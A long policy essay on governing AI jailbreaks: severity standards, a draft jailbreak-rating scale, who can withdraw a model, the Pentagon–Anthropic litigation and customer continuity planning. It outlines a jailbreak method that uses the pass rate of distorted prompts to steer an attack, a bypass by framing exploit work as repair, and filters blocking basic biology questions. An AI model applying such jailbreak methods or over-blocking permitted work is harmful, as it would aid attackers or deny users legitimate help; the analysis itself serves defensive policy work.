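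The baseline of tools already available to attackers is much higher if it includes jailbroken rival models. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. A developer using this baseline can discount any danger that someone with $300 could already create with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

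An absolute standard avoids this problem. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A dangerous pathogen stays in its category however many laboratories hold it. But under an absolute rule, a government could ban a model for providing help that people can also get from a free download, and the ban would prevent very little harm.

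### Any jailbreak or a universal one

No frontier model could meet a standard that forbade every jailbreak. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find. A government that tells a developer to fix a reported bypass or withdraw the model, as Sacks says officials did in June, comes close to imposing that standard unless it also judges how serious the bypass is.

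Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks and usually rates narrow ones as low to moderate in severity, even when they unlock something harmful. This standard is more practical, but a model can soon stop meeting it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says Anthropic's defences withstood about 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak in tests reported in January 2026. In February, UK AISI developed a stronger method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

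Attackers of a closed model usually see only refusals, which don't show how close an attempt came. With the new method, the attacker adds random distortions to a large batch of harmful prompts until some of the prompts get through, and uses the share that gets through as a score. The attacker then gradually removes the distortion, adjusting the attack text to keep the score high, until the prompts read normally and still work.

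In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, but the US government did not respond with export controls. If the government had been concerned mainly with how broadly a jailbreak worked, GPT-5.5 would have been the more obvious target. Officials probably treated the models differently because of what they thought each could do once someone had bypassed its safeguards.

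### Tests of the model itself

Most developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes developers adding safeguards when a model reaches such a threshold and "could enable serious harm without them". Every Forum member has published a framework of this kind that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. A jailbreak can show that the safeguards required at a threshold are too weak, but it does not move the model across that threshold.

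These thresholds are often vague. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", independent audits and clear authority to decide. Developers also change them. Anthropic brought three new versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), into force in the ten weeks to July 8, 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revisions may reflect what the company has learned, but they mean a government or customer cannot treat a threshold as a fixed promise.

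In June, an anonymous official told Axios that anything "at Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration, which would check that the government's own national security systems were hardened enough. Better safeguards on the model would not be sufficient to meet this requirement, because it concerns the government's defences. But the department later lifted its order after Anthropic improved a filter, so the government evidently did not apply the requirement so strictly.

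The EU AI Act's test for systemic risk covers dangers specific to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The danger must be able to spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. The test sets no minimum probability. Its point of comparison changes as the most advanced models improve, whereas the bar described to Axios was fixed at the level of one model.

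### Rules that bind customers

A customer must follow its own sector's rules, and these can make withdrawal more damaging. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks need exit plans for technology services that support critical functions. If the bank's code-review tool is one of these services, the bank must also manage the risk of suddenly losing Fable 5.2, which increases its W.

Many organisations rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, a directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a method under which federal agencies consider their own circumstances. The newsletter criticises CVSS for ignoring whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected system and whether they can automate the attack. The directive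 covers ordinary software flaws, but the same reasoning applies to jailbreaks.

The table compares these standards. The last column is an inference from the public accounts of Amazon's finding.

| Standard | Who uses it | What matters | Amazon's finding under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any jailbreak | No one openly, though the June demand came close | Whether anyone got past a safeguard | Fails |
| Universal jailbreak | Anthropic, in defending Fable 5 | Whether one technique unlocks a wide range of harm | Passes |
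| Capability threshold | Developers | What the model can do, and whether its safeguards match | Changes little unless the bypass exposed a dangerous ability |
| National security bar | A US official in June 2026 | Whether the model is at Mythos level | Hardly matters, since the model was already above the bar |
| Systemic risk | The EU | Foreseeable large-scale harm from the most advanced models | Adds some evidence about safeguards |
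| Cost of a reliable jailbreak | FAR.AI | How much an attacker must spend | Unclear, since Amazon's costs are not public |
| Sector rules | Banks, federal agencies | Effects on the organisation's own systems | Depends on how the organisation uses the model |

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It had worked on the draft with its Glasswing partners, and it cited CVSS as a precedent. A shared scale would let a developer and a government describe a finding in the same terms. The person grading a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

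- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit kits. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.
- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
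- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

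The grader adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

A grader may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. A single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, may be dangerous enough by itself. The developer may have no way to fix the jailbreak soon. Or the jailbreak may combine with other known ones into something much worse. The draft leaves open who decides to raise a level, and whether anyone can raise a finding's level once scoring has stopped at zero.

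Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, to show how a rating on the scale depends on what other tools can do. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large and the level high. If a jailbroken model found it today, the gain would be zero and the level CJS-0, because every scanner now detects it.

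Because the scores are added, a point for being easy to find counts as much as a point for capability gain. This equal weighting seems doubtful, since a powerful trick known only to one hostile government could do far more harm than a weak one that everyone knows. The grader can raise the level, which may correct for this, but only if the grader chooses to do so.

The draft does not link any level to withdrawing a model, so a developer and a government could agree that a jailbreak is CJS-2 and still disagree about whether the model should stay available. Anthropic promises to start work on a fix immediately when it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. CNAS comes closer to a rule for action by listing possible responses, from a patch, to identity checks, to cutting off public access, and recommending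 stronger ones for higher risks, but it does not specify what level of risk calls for each.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

The ratings below are an illustration based on the draft's wording and each side's public account, not official scores.

| Axis | On Anthropic's account | On the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, since weaker models did the same tasks | High, since the bypass opened up dangerous hacking abilities |
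| Breadth | Not scored | Above 0, since the report covered several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Middling: simple requests, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 or the full score, depending on how one reads the draft |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-1 or CJS-2 if the technique is narrow, higher if it is broad |

On this scale, the verdict depends almost entirely on capability gain. If other models could do the same, as Anthropic argues, the level is zero. Anthropic also argues that the jailbreak was simple, but if its comparison with other models is wrong and the gain is above zero, that simplicity would make the finding more severe by raising the scores for ease and perhaps discoverability.

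The entry for discoverability shows a gap in the draft. Amazon reported the technique privately, which suggests a score of 0 if officials regarded Amazon as a trusted reporter. But the technique was to present the work as ordinary repair, which many programmers would try with no intention of attacking anyone. That suggests the full score, which the draft gives to methods so easy to find that they are effectively public.

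Anthropic applies a partly different standard when it decides what to block. It published four categories of request along with the scale. The prohibited category covers ransomware and other plainly harmful work. High-risk dual use covers work that professionals also do, such as developing exploits, and Anthropic blocks this too until it can better verify who is asking. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and Anthropic blocks only some of these requests. The benign category includes debugging and secure coding.

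Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained seems to belong in the low-risk or benign categories, but the code that demonstrated an exploit looks like high-risk dual use. Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, with no exception for those that other models could write. By that standard, the safeguards should have blocked this code, even though it scores zero for capability gain. Anthropic can reasonably block something out of caution and still rate a single failure as minor. But the difference between the blocking rule and the capability-gain score helps explain how one side could see a failed safeguard while the other saw no new danger.

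### A baseline that rises

The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with current tools, so the same jailbreak scores lower as other models improve. In the Log4Shell example, the lower score makes sense because the scanners available to attackers also helped defenders find and repair the flaw. The score would also fall if a rival model became able to write exploits, even though attackers would then have a second source of help and defenders might be no safer than before.

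*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies a similar weakness in developers' own policies. Several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. If ten models came out one after another, each allowing 10% more damage than the best tool before it, the tenth would allow about 2.6 times as much damage as the original tools, although no single release would look like a large step. Graders could guard against this by also publishing a score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the end of 2025.

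### Who does the grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but object to developers grading reports about their own models. A developer that advertises its models' resistance to attack has a reason to understate a successful jailbreak. Resilient Cyber thinks a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have trouble winning trust.

The rule against lowering a level doesn't stop a developer from getting a mild rating by giving a low score for capability gain at the start, where a 0 ends the process. This score also requires the most judgement, because someone has to choose which other tools to compare and how hard to make the tasks. In June, Anthropic chose the comparison models itself.

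Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers be able to appeal to an independent expert. A developer that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and would have to count the decision in published statistics. Later, they would like a third party to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and allow publication after a limited time. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. The conflict of interest they describe is real, although both have an interest in the outcome, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

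CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA grade jailbreaks by reproducing each attack and trying it on models from across the industry. These agencies have the skills and could see classified evidence. But a government that loses little when a model is withdrawn needlessly has a reason to overstate severity, and the NSA had reportedly taken a side on Fable 5. An independent grader would be better placed to estimate how dangerous a jailbreak is, though the government would still need its own threshold for acting.

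Anthropic has addressed some of these criticisms. Anyone can report a suspected cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish the jailbreak once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this programme markedly more transparent than usual. But it pays nothing, and Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers remains closed.

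### Other harms and other scales

The scale covers only hacking, and its axes would need changes before anyone could apply it to biological weapons. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, which is reasonable when the software's maker can fix the flaw. A technique that produced instructions for only one pathogen would be just as narrow, but nobody could fix people's vulnerability to it the way a company fixes software, and a single success might kill a great many people.

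Other scales already cover more kinds of harm. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how well it works across subjects and how dangerous the results are. Its tests include instructions for weaponising anthrax. 0DIN's score treats a technique as more serious if it works on many companies' models, whereas Anthropic's scale treats a jailbreak as less serious if other models give the same help. 0DIN's rating is therefore useful for estimating how many developers need to act, and Anthropic's for estimating how much one developer's fix would achieve.

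CNAS proposed four axes of its own for government use, and one of them, depth, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that lasts through a conversation or an agent's long task. This distinction would have helped describe UK AISI's partial jailbreak of Fable 5.

None of these scales can measure how much a jailbreak matters in the bank's own systems. The newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique poses a very different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change live systems. It recommends moving the work to an existing standards group such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter discloses that its author is a founding member of that project.

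The industry has continued to work on a common standard. Ferreira (2026) reported on November 10 in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, but it is unclear whether the new proposal replaces the earlier draft or whether any government has agreed to use either. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That body could get rival developers to grade jailbreaks the same way, but it would have no authority over when a government acts.

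## Who can switch a model off, and how customers cope

Whatever grade a jailbreak receives, someone still has to decide whether to take the model offline. Anthropic, AWS, the US government and the bank itself could each cut off the bank's programmers from Fable 5.2. Outside evaluators can only publish their findings and try to persuade one of these parties to act. The table's entry for how quickly AWS could act is an inference from its control of the machines.

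| Party | Basis of the power | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Control of the model; contracts with clouds and customers | Hours, as in June 2026 | All users of its own service; cloud customers, if the cloud acts too |
| Cloud provider (AWS) | Control of the machines; terms of service | Probably minutes for one account | Its own customers |
| Government (US) | Export controls, procurement law, its own purchases | Hours for an export order; up to 180 days to clear a model out of military systems | Possibly everyone |
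| Customer (the bank) | Its own decision | Minutes | Its own tool and staff |

Anthropic's power to switch off a model depends on who runs the copy. On Bedrock, the copy is in an account that Anthropic cannot enter, so Anthropic presumably has to ask AWS to stop serving it. Anthropic has even less control over Claude Gov, the models it makes for national security users. Once the US military is using one, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

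A government order can affect more users than it covers. Anthropic, for example, responded to the June ban on foreign users by cutting off everyone. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market.

### Weights that anyone can download

Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model a few weeks after the June withdrawal. If the bank used Kimi K3 through a cloud provider, the provider could stop offering it, but only the bank could switch off a downloaded copy running on its own machines. Moonshot could close its own service and publish a warning, and a government could order hosts in its territory to remove the model, but nobody could recall the private copies.

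Governments can therefore restrict closed models much more easily than open ones, regardless of which are more dangerous. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the June controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code". His claim is overstated if the closed model is well ahead of the open ones, as officials evidently believed Mythos 5 was. But it gets stronger as open models catch up, and Nextgov reported that Chinese ones were already beginning to show similar hacking abilities.

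### What several vetoes do

Suppose five parties can each make a model unavailable, and each wrongly objects to a safe model 5% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that none of them objects to a safe model is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so a safe model becomes unavailable about 23% of the time. Suppose also that each party recognises a dangerous model 60% of the time. The table compares a single veto with rules that require more objections.

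| Objections needed | Safe models removed | Dangerous models removed |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 23% | 99% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 91% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 68% |

The best rule depends on how much loss each kind of error causes. If five of 100 models are dangerous, a single veto removes about 19 more safe models than a rule requiring two objections, and catches about 0.4 more dangerous ones. The single veto is worthwhile only if the loss from leaving a dangerous model up is at least 50 times the loss from withdrawing a safe one. In the earlier example with invented losses, that ratio was 99 for the government, 4 for the developer and 1 for the customer. The parties can therefore disagree about the voting rule before they disagree about any model, since on those figures the government should want a single veto, the developer two objections and the customer three.

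These percentages are correct only if the parties make their mistakes independently. If all five read the same report and react the same way, they act as one party, and every rule removes 5% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. Something like this may have happened in June, if the other companies that called officials were only passing on Amazon's finding.

If the first party to object can always pressure two others into joining it, a three-of-five rule works as if any one party had a veto, and it removes 23% of safe models. Pressure can also suppress objections, as when a cloud provider keeps its doubts to itself because it has invested in the developer.

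### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a closely related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people with the same good intentions can each take a step alone, such as publishing a risky discovery. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. The step happens if even one person judges it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the group acts more often than it should. The problem grows with the number of people who can act.

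A similar problem arises when any one member can block something the others support, because the member with the most pessimistic estimate then decides. Both versions apply to AI models. The most optimistic developer decides whether weights with a given ability become available to download, which can't be reversed. Whether a particular closed model stays up is a reversible decision, made by the most worried party with a veto.

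Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position share their reasons before acting, allow for the chance that they are the outlier, or defer to the group. The Commerce Department did little of this in June if, as Kessler testified, no other agency reviewed its decision. However, they assume that everyone wants the same outcome and differs only in their estimates. The government and the bank also bear different losses, so talking would settle only part of their disagreement.

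### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accepted a usage policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. The department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

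That autumn the department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would ban its product by designating the company a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

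Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Hegseth's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

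Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in two courts. One covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use.

### Two courts, two answers

In March, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California suspended the first designation and the two public orders, and on August 27 she ruled them unlawful. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, had given it no chance to respond first, and had not shown that it met the legal definition of a risk. She reasoned that a government that truly feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating a contract or discussed working with the company on Mythos.

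Anthropic challenged the second designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused to suspend it in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's choice of AI during a war. The department reaffirmed the designation in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). The D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on September 25 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

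The majority held that the 2018 act does not require bad motives. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, explains that the judges read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. The ruling therefore depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a supplier becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce contractual limits that the department considers unreasonable.

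The wording gives each side some support. "Sabotage" implies hostility, so perhaps the general phrase that follows it in the same list should be read the same way. But Congress put "maliciously" before only one item, which would be odd if every item already required malice. The majority's definition is still very broad. In principle, it could cover any developer that trains its model to refuse some requests, because that developer is arranging how the product operates.

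The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because they apply different laws and Judge Lin was also reviewing the sweeping public orders. They do conflict about motive. The D.C. Circuit, in the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), points out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only when the contract talks failed. This is good evidence that the refusal mattered, but it does less to explain why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from customers whose work had nothing to do with the military.

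On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that officials skipped the required notice by asserting urgency in a single sentence (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

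### Is a developer's influence a security risk?

The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in service. In a memo, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic provided evidence that it had no such access, which the government did not rebut. A deployed Claude model stays the same until someone installs a new one. The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a new version before delivering it.

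This second argument is stronger, because a developer's training does influence what its model will refuse. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An officer who relies on such a model might not discover that it will refuse a request until the need is critical.

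Anthropic replies that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and that Anthropic does not supervise those tests. It adds that the best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and that it worked with the agency to remove the problem. Testing should catch a model that refuses routine military work, but it could miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, as it could with any developer's models. The government conceded in Judge Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

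Losing trust in a supplier is a good reason to buy from another, and Judge Lin agreed that the department may choose its suppliers. It is a weaker reason for a formal designation, because both laws require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The department might, for example, have kept the version of the model it had already tested and declined new ones, but Judge Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives it had considered.

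The June withdrawal partly supports the Pentagon's concern. The NSA lost Mythos along with everyone else, so it was apparently using a copy that Anthropic or a cloud provider could switch off. But Anthropic was obeying an order from the Commerce Department, another part of the same government. That order took effect within hours only because Anthropic had the kind of control over its models that the Pentagon had called a danger in March.

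### Contractors and clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the US military. Taken literally, Hegseth's February post would have forced them to choose between that business and Claude, and the bank would have lost its model because of a dispute over autonomous weapons. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's response that a designation under the first law could affect only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government later acknowledged that contractors could still use Anthropic's products commercially. Judge Lin found no legal basis for the wider ban. So the three companies could keep selling Claude to customers like the bank, but not for use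 in the department's systems.

Military contractors were in a harder position. The department had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. Judge Lin's March injunction did not cover the second designation, and A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* warned contractors that they still had duties under that designation. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by lawyers at Blank Rome, advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

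Dropping Claude entirely goes further than the law requires, but it may be cheaper than dropping it only where required. A firm that writes software for both the air force and airlines would otherwise have to keep Claude out of the air force product and prove that it had done so, even though the same engineers may work on both. Anthropic therefore probably loses some customers whom the designation does not legally bind.

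Civilian agencies reacted fastest. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The General Services Administration, which buys technology for many agencies, restored Anthropic's products on April 3, after the injunction. By then, one of Anthropic's partners had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. In asking the court for relief, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026.

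### How customers keep working

Ordinary customers are most often interrupted when Fable 5's filters pass a request to Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) describes these safeguards as a control that customers depend on but don't operate, since Anthropic alone decides what they block. Anthropic says this fallback happens in under 5% of sessions, but that is an average over all users, and a bank that uses the model only for security reviews would probably see it more often. Customers also notice when the filters change. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned in July, some users complained that the filters were blocking even basic biology questions.

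Customers need other preparations for losing a whole model, developer or cloud. The table shows whether the bank's tool would still have some model to call, though not necessarily an equally good one. The second column covers a hypothetical case in which a designation like the Pentagon's applied to the bank.

| Preparation | One model withdrawn | Developer barred | Cloud outage |
|---|---|---|---|
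| An older model from the same developer, on the same cloud | Yes | No | No |
| Another developer's model, on the same cloud | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same model on a second cloud | No | No | Yes |
| A downloaded model on the bank's own machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first preparation was enough in June because Opus 4.8 stayed available, but in February an agency with only that preparation lost all its models.

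A downloaded model covers all three cases, but the bank would have to buy or rent suitable hardware, employ people to run it, and take over the filtering and monitoring that Anthropic and AWS now do. Keeping the model in reserve, for the most urgent reviews only, would cost less than running everything on it.

### What switching costs

Connecting the bank's tool to another model may take an engineer an afternoon, but most of the work comes afterwards. The bank has to adapt its system prompt, because models respond to instructions differently, and repeat its tests with planted flaws. It also has to check the new model's data retention terms and perhaps notify its own customers about a new supplier. Doing all this in advance means paying for a second model that the bank may never need, but if it waits until the first model is switched off, its programmers have no reviewer until the work is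 finished.

The government's timetable suggests roughly how long a large organisation needs to replace a model. When Hegseth declared Claude a threat to national security, he also required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months to allow a "seamless transition". The Department of Health and Human Services, which was disabling Claude, told staff on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". That work would have been more useful before the ban. Trade associations for government contractors told Judge Lin that members had lost contracts and would have to re-engineer products. Their account is plausible, but they supplied no measured costs and supported Anthropic in the case.

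A customer may not know that it depends on a model. Forrester warns that any software supplier can start using a model like Fable 5 overnight. It recommends that customers list which of their suppliers' products contain AI, require suppliers to disclose the underlying models, and ask important suppliers for their plans over the next 12 to 24 months.

Banking rules already deal with the failure of a technology supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires a bank to consider, before signing a contract for a critical function, whether it could easily replace the supplier. The contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere. These rules protect the bank well if Anthropic retires a model or AWS ends a contract. They would have been little help on June 12, because a supplier cannot keep the service running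 if a government threatens it with criminal penalties for doing so.

### A concentrated supply chain

A second supplier protects the bank only if it keeps working when the first fails. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. If both run on the same cloud and that cloud causes all the failures, they will be down together for about 88 hours a year.

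Shared dependencies are likely because a few companies have a large share of the industry's connections. In the network that Cen and colleagues built from public documents, the best-connected 10% of companies account for about 80% of the links. The part of the network for models contains 1,204 companies, but its links are as concentrated as if 28 companies shared them equally. The part for chips and computing power contains 740 companies, and its links are as concentrated as if 18 shared them equally. Concentration has risen since late 2023, even as the number of companies has grown.

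These figures count reported relationships, so a small pilot project counts as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues think that figures weighted by revenue would probably show more concentration. The search also started from large model providers, which makes those companies look more central than a neutral search would. The ranking at the top is still believable. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic have the most links between otherwise separate groups of companies, so a failure at one of them could spread widely.

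Ownership and hosting also link the bank's options. Google has invested in Anthropic, sells Claude, develops rival models and serves OpenAI's models on its cloud. Moving from Claude on Bedrock to an OpenAI model on Google Cloud would protect the bank from an outage at AWS or a ban on Anthropic. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, is subject to the US government, as its restricted first release of GPT-5.6 showed.

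## What laws and government agreements require of each party

The bank must plan for losing Fable 5.2, but no AI law requires it to tell Anthropic if the model does something dangerous. AI laws in Europe and the United States place most of their duties on developers, who control the model but may be the last to learn of an incident. The EU and several US states have put these duties into law, while the US federal government has relied mainly on agreements with developers.

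### How the EU divides the duties

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or system and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Anthropic is the provider of Fable 5.2, and the bank is both provider and deployer of its review tool because it built the tool for its own use.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models. The duties for AI systems depend on how people use them. A tool that scores loan applicants is high-risk under the act, but one that reviews code for a bank generally isn't, even though a flaw it misses could cause customers to lose their money.

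| Role | In the bank's case | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Anthropic | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | August 2, 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Presumably Anthropic | The above, plus testing, risk reduction, security and reports of serious incidents | August 2, 2025 |
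| Provider of a high-risk system | The bank, if it built a tool to score loan applicants | Risk management, record-keeping, a design that allows human oversight | December 2, 2027 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The bank, if it used that tool | Competent human overseers, monitoring, logs kept for at least six months, notice of serious incidents | December 2, 2027 |

The duties in the last two rows were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them and came into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, lists the new dates, including August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems built into other products. The amendments left the developers' duties in place, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

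Customers who use AI for sensitive decisions will therefore come under the act 28 months after the developers. These customers are often the first to see a system go wrong, so the delay postpones some of the most useful reports.

### When a customer becomes a provider

Writing a system prompt doesn't make the bank the provider of Fable 5.2, nor would ordinary retraining. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider of it if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations (an invented figure), the bank's retraining would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵, far more than a code-review tool would justify. Even then, the bank's duties as a provider would cover only the modification.

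This test is easy to apply, but it measures computing power, which is a poor guide to danger. Someone can train away a downloaded model's refusals with very little computing power and stay well below the threshold.

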